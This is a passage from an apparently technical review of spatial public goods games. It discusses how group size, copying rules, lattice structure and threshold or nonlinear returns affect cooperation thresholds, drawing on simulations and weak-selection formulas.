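The survival rate here is invented, but it shows how lattice size alone could decide the result. One surviving defector is usually enough for recovery, because at r/G = 0.6 and K/G = 0.1 it has at least a 98 per cent chance of being copied before it changes strategy itself. Szolnoki and Perc used 640,000 players for their time courses, which they averaged over 50 runs. Cooperators went extinct in that average, so defectors must have recovered in every run. Their snapshots come from a much smaller lattice, where a player in groups of 301 collects payoffs from an area about a fifth as wide as the lattice. The snapshots are therefore better evidence of how the reversal happens than of the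 exact r/G at which it begins.

The same difficulty arises in games with more than two strategies. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) used lattices with sides of 400 to 6,000 sites, and warns that a simulation may miss the stable outcome if the lattice is no wider than the patterns that form on it. In *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (2016), where some players withdraw from certain games, a state without defectors could develop from a random start only if the lattice was large enough, so a small lattice can hide the success of cooperators as well as their defeat.

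*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports that for some parameter values, even a lattice of 7,200 × 7,200 sites failed to reach the most stable outcome from a random start. The population quickly settled into an intermediate state, which kept slower and more complex arrangements from forming. The remedy was a prepared start, in which different parts of the lattice began with different combinations of strategies. Prepared starts can reveal outcomes that random ones miss, but for large groups they don't show how high cooperation would rise from a random arrangement before collapsing.

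Larger populations can also require longer runs. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's noiseless networks, wandering clusters of defectors merge when they meet, and the number of defectors falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. Takiguchi and Nemoto ran these simulations for up to 150,000 Monte Carlo steps, compared with 5,000 for most of their others. The time until only one cluster remains grows in proportion to the number of players, and without noise that last cluster never disappears. In an infinite network, some clusters never meet, so cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely.

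When payoffs are summed over all groups, a lone defector earns more than every cooperator on the lattice if r is below G. If a simulation with r below G ends in full cooperation, researchers can test the result by turning a few scattered players into defectors and continuing the run.

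## Exact thresholds when payoffs only weakly affect copying

In the simulations of very large groups, a player's payoff strongly affected whether others copied that player. When payoffs have only a slight effect, an exact formula gives the threshold for cooperation, and group size matters much less. Under the copying rule that Szolnoki and Perc used, the threshold in a large population is the well-mixed value, r = G, for groups of any size. Under another common rule, the lattice helps cooperation, but groups of nine already get nearly all the benefit that larger groups could get.

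### Random copying as the starting point

If payoffs had no effect, players would copy random neighbours, a process called the voter model. Eventually, every strategy on the lattice would descend from one original player. Each of the N players is equally likely to be that ancestor, which is why the definition of the fixation threshold r* uses 1/N.

A small effect of payoffs is easier to analyse because it hardly changes the patterns that the two strategies form. Researchers can work out those patterns from random copying alone, then calculate what cooperators and defectors would earn on average in them. Selection favours the strategy that earns more. When payoffs matter more, they change the patterns, which in turn changes the payoffs, so this method no longer works.

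Wang and Szolnoki used this method for square lattices and checked the results by simulation. They measured the strength of selection as the size of a contribution divided by the noise, which they fixed at 0.1 for payoffs averaged over a player's games. Szolnoki and Perc used an equivalent noise level, a tenth of the group size for payoffs summed over G games. But Wang and Szolnoki's players contributed 0.01 or 0.001 units instead of 1, so selection was 100 or 1,000 times weaker than in Szolnoki and Perc's study.

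Wang and Szolnoki started their simulations with half the players cooperating. Random copying alone would then end in full cooperation half the time, so selection favours cooperation if the average final share of cooperators is above one half. The average rose above one half at the predicted values of r. The evidence is strongest for small lattices, where they did two million runs on 5 × 5 sites and 10,000 runs on 20 × 20 sites. Each result for 100 × 100 sites comes from a single run.

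### Payoffs as random walks

Imagine a walk that starts at a cooperator and moves to a random neighbour at each step. Let s(n) be the probability that the player reached after n steps cooperates, and let π(n) be that player's expected payoff per game. In groups of five, a player's five games have 25 places between them:

- The player itself fills one place in its own group.
- Its neighbours fill eight places, four in the player's group and four at the centres of their own groups.
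- The neighbours' neighbours fill the other 16. Four of these places belong to the player again, because a two-step walk can lead straight back.

Each cooperator in one of these places adds r/25 to the average payoff, and a cooperating player pays 1 per game, so

π(n) = (r/25)·[s(n) + 8·s(n+1) + 16·s(n+2)] − s(n).

For groups of any size, the numbers 1, 8 and 16 become 1, 2(G − 1) and (G − 1)², and 25 becomes G².

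Strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, so players near a cooperator are more likely than average to cooperate too. In a large population, the drop from s(n) to s(n+1) is proportional to p(n), the probability that a random walk of n steps ends where it began. A walk of zero steps stays at its starting point, so p(0) = 1, and a single step always leads away, so p(1) = 0. One of the G − 1 possible second steps leads back, so p(2) = 1/(G − 1).

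Only p(3) depends on the shape of the lattice, because returning in exactly three steps requires a triangle of neighbours. Von Neumann neighbourhoods contain no triangles, so p(3) = 0. With Moore neighbourhoods, the first step is equally likely to lead to a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the start, which shares four neighbours with it, or to a diagonal neighbour, which shares two. The second step must reach one of these shared neighbours, and the third then returns to the start with probability 1/8, so p(3) = (1/2 × 4/8 + 1/2 × 2/8) × 1/8 = 3/64.

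### Who competes with whom

Under pairwise comparison, a player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and copies it according to the Fermi rule. A cooperator therefore competes with players one step away, and selection favours cooperation if π(0) > π(1). For groups of five in a large population, the drops in s give

(r/25)·(1 + 8 × 0 + 16 × 1/4) > 1,

which simplifies to r > 5. The same calculation for any group size gives r > G. The return probability p(3) does not appear in it, so the arrangement of neighbours makes no difference. Below r = G, where contributing costs more than it returns, the lattice gives cooperators no help under this rule.

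Death-birth updating is the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues used, in which neighbours compete to fill a site that a random player gives up. The competitors all border the same site, so they are two steps apart, and the condition is π(0) > π(2). Each difference now covers two successive drops:

(r/25)·[1 + 8 × 1/4 + 16 × (1/4 + p(3))] > 1.

With p(3) = 0 this becomes r > 25/7, or about 3.57. The general threshold is

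r* = G² / [(G − 1)²·p(3) + G + 2].

A cooperator's contributions benefit nearby players most. Under pairwise comparison, it competes with those same players, and their gains cancel what it gains from the cooperators around it. Under death-birth updating with von Neumann neighbourhoods, adjacent players never compete for the same site, so a cooperator's competitors are further away and less likely to have cooperators around them.

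Wang and Szolnoki also analysed an imitation rule in which the player keeps its site and competes with its neighbours to decide its next strategy. Under this rule, a cooperator competes partly with players one step away and partly with those two steps away. In groups of five, the nearer players have a weight of 1/3, which raises the threshold from 3.57 to 3.95. In groups of 25, their weight is 1/13 and the threshold is 16.5, close to the death-birth value of 16.0.

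Adding inertia, a tendency to keep one's current strategy, gives the nearer players more weight and raises the threshold towards r = G. This change in who competes with whom is enough to explain the higher threshold. Wang and Szolnoki instead attribute it to slower clustering, which leaves defectors more boundaries at which to exploit cooperators. Their own results for pairwise comparison are evidence against that explanation, because inertia also slows copying there but doesn't change the threshold.

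### The benefit of larger groups levels off

The next table gives the thresholds for large populations on the square lattice. In groups of 13, the neighbourhood extends two steps in a straight line and one step diagonally. Groups of 25 are five-by-five blocks. The last column is for players who have the same neighbours but play a separate two-person public goods game with each. Its thresholds follow from the rule b/c > k, where the benefit to the partner is r/2 and the net cost is 1 − r/2.

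| Group size G | p(3) | Death-birth r* | Death-birth r*/G | Pairwise comparison r*/G | Games in pairs, death-birth, r*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 3/64 | 5.79 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 5/144 | 8.45 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 1/48 | 16.03 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.96 |

Larger groups need a higher r for cooperation under both rules. The threshold relative to group size, r/G, does not change with group size under pairwise comparison. Under death-birth updating, it falls as groups grow from five to nine players and hardly changes after that.

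It would not fall much further in groups of hundreds. Counting the triangles for square blocks of any size turns the death-birth formula into

r*/G = 16G / (25G − 1),

which approaches 16/25, or 0.64, as groups grow. This limit is a calculation from Wang and Szolnoki's formula and not a simulated result. It reflects how far neighbouring groups overlap. In a large block, a player and a random neighbour are on average a quarter of the block's width apart in each direction. Their blocks therefore share three quarters of their width and three quarters of their height, or 9/16 of their area. The denominator of the death-birth formula is then close to G + 9G/16 = 25G/16. Groups of nine, at 0.643, are already within half a per cent of the limit. For round groups the limit is slightly lower, about 0.63.

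The last column of the table separates the effect of groups from the effect of having more neighbours. With 24 neighbours, players who meet in pairs need a per-capita return of 0.96, while players who meet in groups of 25 need only 0.64. More neighbours make cooperation harder, but playing in groups more than offsets this. *When selection pays* (2024) covers intermediate cases, in which players choose only some of their neighbours to form a group. For pairs, the smallest groups, its prediction agrees with the known death-birth result for the prisoner's dilemma.

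Playing in groups helps this much only because the lattice has triangles. Without them, larger groups make cooperation harder, even when measured by r/G. On a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours but no two of a player's neighbours are linked, p(3) is zero and r*/G equals G/(G + 2), which rises from 0.71 in groups of five to 0.82 in groups of nine and 0.93 in groups of 25.

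*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023) explains why triangles matter in groups but not in pairs. In a group game, a player's payoff also depends on people two steps away, and triangles determine how many of those people are its neighbours as well. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient C, the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are linked to each other. In terms of C, the death-birth threshold for large populations is

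r* = G² / [(G − 2)·C + G + 2].

Since C cannot exceed 1, r*/G cannot fall below one half on any lattice. In Szolnoki and Perc's groups of 301, cooperation survived once r/G was a little above 0.24, so weak selection cannot account for their result under either rule.

### The cost of a small population

The thresholds above apply to populations much larger than a single group. In smaller ones, each contribution reaches a larger fraction of the cooperator's competitors, and the threshold rises. Under pairwise comparison it is

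r* = G(N − 1)/(N − G),

which is above G in every finite population. The next table shows both thresholds for groups of 25.

| Lattice | Players | Death-birth r* | Pairwise comparison r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 23.1 | 33.0 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 17.3 | 26.6 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 16.1 | 25.1 |
| Very large | no limit | 16.0 | 25.0 |

On a small enough lattice, even death-birth updating no longer favours cooperation inside the dilemma. With groups of nine on a 5 × 5 lattice, the threshold is about 9.9, so each contributed unit must return more than one unit to the contributor. If a single group contains the whole population (N = G), no synergy factor is high enough to favour cooperation under either rule, as in the earlier whole-lattice example.

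The penalty is negligible in the large simulations. For groups of 445 among 160,000 players, it raises the pairwise-comparison threshold by about 0.3 per cent. Population size therefore doesn't explain why the results of those simulations differ from the weak-selection formula.

### From pair approximation to exact results

The first formulas for group games on networks came from pair approximation, which Li and co-workers applied to public goods games in 2014. The method assumes an infinite population in which everyone has k neighbours and there are no triangles. It follows the overall fraction of cooperators, x, together with the probability q that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. In their review of the mathematics, Wang and colleagues explain that under weak selection q settles much faster than x changes, at

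q = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

Local copying has a weaker effect when neighbourhoods are large. Even when cooperators are very rare, a given neighbour of a cooperator cooperates with probability 1/3 if players have four neighbours, but only 1/23 if they have 24.

Because the method ignores triangles, it gives a death-birth threshold of G²/(G + 2). This is correct for von Neumann neighbourhoods, but for Moore neighbourhoods it gives 7.36 instead of 5.79, and for five-by-five blocks 23.1 instead of 16.0. These overestimates make the lattice seem to give large groups almost no help. In 2019 Su and co-workers published exact results for finite populations, which include the effect of triangles. Wang and Szolnoki's formulas for the square lattice agree with them.

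Pair approximation remains useful for more complicated games. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (2016) applied it to any two-strategy game in which all players have the same role. For a large class of such games, death-birth updating on a network favoured cooperation more than a well-mixed population did.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, extended the method to any number of strategies. They made use of the equality r* = G under pairwise comparison, which means that the network has no effect on the contest between cooperators and defectors. Any network effect that appears after adding a third strategy must therefore involve that strategy.

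Their first example adds players who contribute and also pay to fine each defector in the group. In a well-mixed population with r below G, full defection is stable however large the fine is. On a network, a large enough fine makes it unstable. With r = 3, four neighbours per player and a cost of 0.7 for each act of punishment, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.6. With fines below 0.9, however, punishment is less effective on the network than in a well-mixed population. So although pairwise comparison makes network structure irrelevant for two strategies when each additional contribution has the same value, it does not do so in general.

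### Networks of any shape

Every player on a lattice has an equivalent position, which is not true of most real networks. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024), a preprint published in *Science Advances* in 2026, analyses networks without this symmetry by tracing strategies backwards in time. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, until the trails from any two players meet at a common source. Two players whose trails usually meet soon are likely to hold the same strategy.

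The expected time until the trails meet, called the coalescence time, satisfies a set of linear equations that depend only on the network. Combining these times with the payoffs of the public goods game gives r*. Pairwise comparison uses the times for players one step apart, and death-birth updating uses those for players two steps apart.

The clearest example is a star, in which many leaves are each linked only to a central hub. Each leaf plays in two groups, a pair centred on itself and a large group centred on the hub. Under death-birth updating, a leaf that gives up its strategy can only take the hub's, so the only real competition is among leaves for the hub's site. All leaves receive the same share from the hub's group. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 units in total and gets back r/2 from its contribution to its own pair, which other leaves do not receive. It therefore has the advantage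 if r/2 > 2, or r > 4, however many leaves there are. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold approaches 4 as the number of leaves grows.

In a star with many leaves, a leaf gains from contributing once r exceeds 4, because it gives 2 units and gets back about half of r from its own pair and almost nothing from the hub's group. The threshold for cooperation is also 4, so the star favours cooperating leaves only when they would gain from contributing anyway. Wang and Su nevertheless call the star particularly favourable to cooperation, because its threshold stays at 4 however large the hub's group is.

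Linking the hubs of two stars has a larger effect. With many leaves, the threshold falls to 8/3 under pairwise comparison and 20/11 under death-birth updating. A leaf then gets back only 1.33 or 0.91 of the 2 units it contributes, so the network favours cooperation even when contributing is a net loss to the leaf. If payoffs are summed over all games rather than averaged, the death-birth threshold falls to 1, the value above which contributions create a net benefit. This happens because leaves copy their hub's strategy. A cooperating hub soon has many cooperating leaves and earns about r − 1 in each leaf's pair, while a defecting hub ends up among defectors and earns nothing. When one hub's site becomes vacant, the other hub's large total payoff outweighs those of the leaves competing to fill it.

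Wang and Su also studied random networks of 100 players, made by randomly redirecting links in a ring where everyone had two neighbours on each side. The threshold rose as the number of triangles fell, but the effect was notable only under death-birth updating. The formula for regular networks gives a death-birth threshold of 2.94 for a very long ring with no redirected links (C = 1/2), compared with 3.57 for a network with groups of five and no triangles. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is r = 5 for both.

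In other random networks, adding links raised the threshold, partly because players with more neighbours form larger groups. Making the number of neighbours more unequal helped cooperation slightly at first and then harmed it. Wang and Su caution that unequal networks may also have different numbers of triangles, so the effect of inequality alone is unclear.

### Do group games favour cooperation under every rule?

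Wang and Su conclude that, under all the common copying rules, public goods games can support cooperation on every network except one in which everyone is linked to everyone else. They calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players and compared them with those for the donation game.

| Copying rule | Public goods game: networks with r* of 30 or less | Donation game: networks that can favour cooperation |
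|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 98.64% | none |
| Death-birth | 99.12% | 48.48% |
| Birth-death | 99.06% | none |

In birth-death updating, a successful player is chosen first and its strategy replaces that of a random neighbour.

The contrast is less decisive than it looks, because a limit of r = 30 is very high for groups of at most eight. At that limit, each contributed unit returns at least 3.75 units to its contributor. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the public goods game supports cooperation under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating only when r is above G(N − 1)/(N − G). This threshold is always more than G, so the dilemma has already disappeared when r reaches it.

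The donation game has no such range, because a cooperator always bears a positive net cost. In a large regular population, the public goods result that r must exceed G is equivalent to the donation game result that no benefit is large enough, because pairwise comparison favours cooperation only when the net cost of contributing is negative. In the public goods game, that cost falls to zero at r = G. Much of the advantage in the table therefore comes from counting the contributor's own share of the pool. Wang and Su acknowledge this effect, which they call self-reciprocity, and note that the game may not be a dilemma when r is above G.

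They add that self-reciprocity is not enough, because cooperators lose on a fully connected network however large r is. Without separate groups, the gain doesn't show up in the payoffs that imitators compare. Under pairwise comparison, the square lattice provides only this separation. The linked stars support cooperation under both rules while the game is still a social dilemma, so the claim is better founded for some unequal networks than for lattices.

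Real networks have so far given less encouraging results. Wang and Su calculated thresholds for alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, working preferences among 29 school students, feeding links among 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades, and body contact among 17 barn swallows. In all four, r* was higher than the average number of neighbours under every rule. Among the tribes, it ranged from about 13 to 17, although the average group had just over eight members. These thresholds are high largely because there are so few tribes. Even on a regular network of 16 players in groups of eight, pairwise comparison would require r = 15.

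Rules under which players choose between whole groups can support cooperation more strongly. In the general networks of groups described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of group size depended on the rule. When players preferred successful groups and then copied a random member, larger groups lowered the required r/G. When they also preferred successful members within the group, smaller groups were generally better. When they picked a group at random and then preferred its successful members, the required r/G stayed above 1, as it did under pairwise comparison.

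### Why weak and strong selection disagree

Szolnoki and Perc's simulations with donors from the focal group can be compared directly with the weak-selection formula because only the strength of selection differs. In both cases, players have the same neighbours, add up their payoffs from the same G games and copy one random neighbour under the Fermi rule. The formula gives r*/G = 1 for every group size, while the simulated survival threshold was about 0.75 in groups of five and a little above 0.24 in groups of 301. Under this rule, large groups help cooperation only when payoffs strongly affect copying.

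The shape of cluster boundaries helps explain this. In groups of five, as calculated earlier, a cooperator leads an adjacent defector by 11 contributions on a straight edge but by only 3 when it is alone among defectors. The break-even r is 25 divided by this lead, so a threshold of r* = 5 corresponds to an average lead of 5, the number of contributions the cooperator itself makes. Random copying produces such ragged boundaries that, on average, the other cooperators nearby benefit the cooperator and the defector equally.

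When groups are s-by-s blocks, cooperators' average lead under random copying is s² contributions, while their lead on a straight edge is s³. For 17-by-17 blocks, these leads are 289 and 4,913. Large groups give cooperators a very big advantage along straight edges, but random copying rarely produces such edges.

Strong selection changes the boundaries between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator alone among defectors almost immediately becomes a defector, as do most cooperators that stick out from a cluster. Under weak selection, these exposed cooperators survive nearly as well as other players, and there are always many of them. Strong selection also limits the effect of a bad position. A player whose payoff trails by ten times the noise is almost certain to switch, so trailing by thirty times the noise hardly raises the probability. Under weak selection, the effect of a payoff difference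 keeps growing with its size, even for the largest losses.

The two thresholds also differ in that r_c measures survival and r* measures takeover. For groups of five, the pairwise-comparison value of r* = 5 lies between the benchmark simulations' thresholds for survival (3.74) and full cooperation (5.49). The death-birth value of 3.57 happens to be close to the survival threshold, but it belongs to a different copying rule, and the two values are no longer close in large groups.

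The ranking of lattices can also differ between models. On the kagome lattice, one third of the possible links between a player's neighbours exist, which gives a death-birth threshold of 3.13 for groups of five. This is more favourable to cooperation than the square lattice's threshold of 3.57. But Flores and colleagues found more cooperators on the square lattice when payoffs strongly affected copying and accumulated over all groups. Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, the two lattices have the same threshold.

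Wang and colleagues describe the theory as a complement to simulation. The exact results require weak selection, a population that eventually settles on one strategy, and fairly simple games. On irregular networks, the calculation also needs a lot of memory because it uses an N² × N² matrix for N players. A laptop cannot do it for populations of around 1,000, though the same laptop can simulate 160,000 players. The largest published calculation covered about 5,000. Regular lattices avoid this problem because they have explicit formulas.

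A more basic limitation is that the mathematics describes only local arrangements of strategies, not changes over long distances and times. In large groups under strong selection, these changes, including the late recovery of defectors, largely determine the outcome.

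## Public goods with thresholds and other uneven returns

So far, every contribution has been worth the same to the group, however many others contribute, which is why a group game has the same payoffs as a set of two-player games. In the conversion that Hauert and Szabó give, each player plays a donation game with each of the other G − 1 members, and a cooperator pays a cost γ to give each partner a benefit β. The payoffs match those of the public goods game if

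β = r/G and γ = (G − r) / [G(G − 1)].

With r = 3 and G = 5, the benefit is 0.6 and the cost is 0.1. A cooperator with two other cooperators in its group receives 2 × 0.6 and loses 4 × 0.1, for a net payoff of 0.8, the same as in the group game.

The conversion fails if the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, argue that this is normal in nature, and cite a review that found no proportional public goods outside behavioural experiments. Most models have kept proportional returns. Takiguchi and Nemoto, for example, define the pool as a general function of the number of cooperators, then follow earlier studies in making it proportional to that number.

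A group produces a threshold good only if at least M members contribute. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* gives the example of cooperative hunting, where it may take several predators to surround the prey. With other goods, each contribution adds more than the one before (rising marginal returns) or less (falling marginal returns).

### Pivotal players

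Suppose a group of five needs three contributors. If it has them, each member receives 3, and otherwise no one receives anything. Contributing costs 1.

| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A player gains by contributing only when exactly two others do. The player is then pivotal, meaning that its choice decides whether the group gets the good. If each of the others contributes with probability x, the chance of being pivotal is

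C(G − 1, M − 1) · x^(M−1) · (1 − x)^(G−M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b players from a. Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, multiply this chance by the reward and subtract the cost to find whether contributing pays on average.

The next table applies their formula to groups whose threshold is just over half of their members, when half of the other players contribute. The reward to each member stays at 3 in one column and grows with group size in the other, as it does when r/G is constant.

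| Group size G | Contributors needed | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain, reward of 3 | Expected gain, reward of 0.6G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 5 | 27.3% | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 13 | 16.1% | −0.52 | 1.42 |
| 301 | 151 | 4.6% | −0.86 | 7.31 |

The chance that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of group size. A reward that grows in proportion to the group more than makes up for this, but a fixed reward doesn't, so the effect of group size again depends on what is held constant as the group grows.

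These cases are favourable because the share of contributors is close to the share needed. If 40 per cent contribute and the group needs 60 per cent, a player is pivotal 35 per cent of the time in a group of five, 3 per cent in a group of 25, and about once in 800 billion games in a group of 301. No realistic reward could make contributing worthwhile in the largest group. Large groups with thresholds therefore depend much more than small ones on how many people already contribute.

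The volunteer's dilemma differs in that one contributor is enough for a group of any size. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) reports that the fraction of volunteers falls as groups grow, and that larger groups tend to produce too little of the good. If volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit, for example, the population settles at a volunteering probability of 0.33 per player in groups of five and 0.06 in groups of 25. The chance that somebody volunteers falls only from 87 to 81 per cent.

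Thresholds also change the well-mixed benchmark. In the example with five players and a reward of 3, a player earns more on average by contributing if between 38 and 62 per cent of the population contribute. A well-mixed population that starts with more than 38 per cent cooperators therefore settles at 62 per cent, even though r is below G. With a threshold good, the survival of cooperation when r is below G is no longer evidence that players' positions help it.

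### Rising and falling returns

Hauert and McAvoy studied a smoother kind of unevenness in well-mixed populations. The synergy factor changes in equal steps from r₁, when one member contributes, to r_G, when everyone does. In a large population with a fraction x of cooperators, contributing pays on average if

r₁ + 2x(r_G − r₁) > G.

With rising returns, this condition can fail when cooperators are rare and hold when they are common. The population then ends in full cooperation or full defection, depending on its initial share of cooperators. With falling returns, the condition can hold only while cooperators are rare, in which case cooperators and defectors coexist. The table shows one example of each.

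| Group size G | Rising returns (r from 3 to 7): cooperators take over if they start above | Falling returns (r from 12 to 6): share of cooperators settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 58% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 33% |
| 9 | 75% | 25% |
| 11 | never | 8% |

Larger groups do worse in both columns, which agrees with Hauert and McAvoy's results. But dividing the condition by G shows that group size has no effect if r₁/G and r_G/G stay the same.

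In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) let each contribution be worth δ times the one before. In their well-mixed population, cooperators can spread from very small numbers only if the first contribution's synergy factor, r, exceeds G. Full cooperation is stable if r exceeds G/δ^(G−1). With δ = 1.2, this stability threshold is 2.41 in groups of five and 2.09 in groups of nine. The larger groups can maintain full cooperation at a lower r, as well as a lower r/G, because later contributions are worth more, with the ninth worth 4.3 times the first.

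Sheng and colleagues extended their calculation for networks of groups, which uses death-birth updating, to the same kind of good. They again conclude that cooperation is harder in groups of three than in pairs, whether returns rise or fall. The next table shows their thresholds divided by group size, for players who each belong to four groups. It gives this per-capita return in two ways, for the first contribution alone and for the average contribution when everyone contributes.

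| Value of each further contribution | First contribution: pairs | First contribution: threes | Average contribution: pairs | Average contribution: threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the one before | 1.01 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| the same | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 times the one before | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With rising returns, groups of three need less than pairs by one measure and more by the other. With falling returns, both comparisons are reversed. Dividing by group size gave a single answer for proportional goods, but goods with uneven returns have no single per-capita return to compare.

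Under weak selection in a well-mixed population, the success of cooperation can depend only on the synergy factor when everyone in a group contributes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the synergy factor vary in any way with the number of contributors. With rare random changes of strategy, cooperators were more common than defectors in the long run if the synergy factor at full contribution exceeded the usual pairwise-comparison threshold, G(N − 1)/(N − G), whatever its value with fewer contributors. In simulations with 100 players in groups of five, the predicted threshold of about 5.2 held even when the synergy factor was only 1.1 unless all five contributed. As the population moves between full defection and full cooperation, it passes through every mixture, so a player is equally likely to be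 the first contributor, the last, or any in between. The gains from these positions add up to the output of a full group.

This criterion compares cooperators with defectors, while the fixation threshold r* compares a lone cooperator's probability of taking over the population with chance. Early returns do matter for fixation. Hauert and McAvoy found that a lone cooperator in a large population is more likely than chance to take over if (r₁ + 2r_G)/3 exceeds G. In groups of eight with r rising from 3 to 9, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run, but a lone cooperator is still less likely than chance to take over.

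### Critical mass on the lattice

*Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) studies public goods with thresholds on lattices of 10,000 to a million players. A group gave each member r if at least M of them contributed, and nothing otherwise. Players added up their payoffs from all G groups they belonged to and copied neighbours under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. The groups had 5, 9, 13 or 25 members on the square lattice and 7, 13 or 19 on the triangular lattice.

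With groups of five and M = 1, a small fraction of cooperators survived even at extremely low r. Szolnoki and Perc explain that a single cooperator supplies each group, and conclude that the frequency of cooperators is proportional to 1/G². But each cooperator belongs to G groups, so for every group to have exactly one, one player in G would have to cooperate, or 20 per cent in groups of five. A frequency of 1/G² would leave most groups without a cooperator.

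At r/G = 0.6, an intermediate threshold gave the most cooperation at every group size and on both lattices. Cooperators die out at this return in the proportional game with groups of five. Snapshots for groups of 25 show three outcomes. The table lists them with two calculations: how many groups reach the threshold in a random start with half the players cooperating, and what players earn at the corner of a large cluster of cooperators, assuming groups are five-by-five blocks.

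| Contributors needed, of 25 | Groups that reach it at the start | Corner cooperator's payoff | Adjacent defector's payoff | Outcome in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost all | 335 | 285 | scattered cooperators among a majority of defectors |
| 17 | 5.4% | 20 | 15 | high cooperation |
| 22 | 0.008% | −10 | 0 | cooperators extinct in about 100 Monte Carlo steps |

On a straight edge, the threshold makes no difference to who earns more. A cooperator there always belongs to s more successful groups than the defector opposite, where s is the width of a block, so it earns more if r > s, the same condition as for a proportional good. The results for thresholds of 17 and 22 differ because of the corners. A corner cooperator belongs to three successful groups when the threshold is 17 but only one when it is 22, and the income from one group does not cover the cooperator's 25 contributions.

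Low thresholds fail for another reason. Once a group has more contributors than it needs, any one of them can defect without reducing the group's output, so defectors spread through clusters until groups have few contributors to spare. With M = 2, many members can defect before a group fails, but with M = 17, a group of 25 fails once more than eight defect. The defectors then lose their income too. Szolnoki and Perc describe this sudden loss as a stronger check on defectors than any in the proportional game, where defectors near cooperators always receive some benefit.

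They also conclude that the best threshold produces far more cooperation than the proportional game. The comparison favours the threshold good, because a group that meets the threshold receives as much as if everyone had contributed. At r = 15, for example, if 17 of 25 members contribute and this meets the threshold, each member receives 15 before costs, compared with 10.2 from a proportional good.

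The study found that an intermediate threshold was best at every group size tested. This is not a claim that larger groups cooperate more. The noise parameter K stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the larger groups had relatively less noise.

### Cheap and expensive cooperation

Szolnoki and Perc used one level of noise throughout. In *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, Czárán and Scheuring (2025) varied the strength of selection instead. They placed 90,000 individuals on a square lattice as a model of microbes or tumour cells that share what they secrete. Each individual played one game with its eight neighbours. If at least M of the nine cooperated, all nine received 1. Each cooperator paid a cost c whether or not the group reached that threshold.

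Two neighbours then competed for each other's sites. The better-paid one won with probability

1/2 + (σ/2) × (payoff difference)/(1 + c),

where σ is the strength of selection. In some simulations, individuals also swapped places with their neighbours.

With M = 4 and no swapping, cooperators were more common under weak selection when the cost of cooperation was at most about 0.15, but more common under strong selection when it was 0.20 or higher. "Weak" here means a small but definite σ, such as 0.1 or 0.05, rather than the mathematical limit used for r*.

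Czárán and Scheuring trace both effects to patch size. Stronger selection broke large patches into smaller ones, which helped whichever strategy was rarer.

When the contribution c is small, defectors are rare. A lone defector in a successful group earns c more than its neighbours. At c = 0.10, it wins 54.5 per cent of its contests under the strongest selection (σ = 1) but only 50.5 per cent at σ = 0.1. Strong selection therefore lets many more lone defectors start patches, but these stay small because defectors in a large patch get no benefit and lose 91 per cent of their contests against cooperators in successful groups.

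When the cost of cooperation is high, cooperators are rare and survive only in clusters big enough to meet the threshold. Strong selection keeps these clusters compact by quickly removing cooperators that stick out from the edges. If defectors cut through a large compact cluster, both halves may still be big enough to grow again. Under weak selection, clusters have irregular arms, and defectors cut off pieces too small to survive. Czárán and Scheuring support this account with snapshots and videos. Their approximate equations, which track only how often individuals have cooperating neighbours, do not reproduce the effect, so the effect probably depends on cluster shape.

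Higher thresholds also helped cooperators up to a point. At c = 0.15 without swapping, they coexisted with defectors at thresholds of three to five and could take over at six or seven. With M = 7, a defector gets nothing once two of its neighbours defect, so patches of defectors stay tiny and often vanish by chance under weak selection. At higher costs, or when individuals swapped places, defectors won at these thresholds. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes the same pattern in a related spatial model, where cooperation rises with the threshold and then collapses abruptly when the threshold gets too close to the neighbourhood size.

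Czárán and Scheuring simulated only groups of nine, so their results don't show whether larger groups would help. When they state that cooperators always die out in a well-mixed population, they assume that the two competitors belong to each other's groups. If groups are drawn independently, cooperators can persist, as in the earlier example with five players.

### Larger groups on other networks

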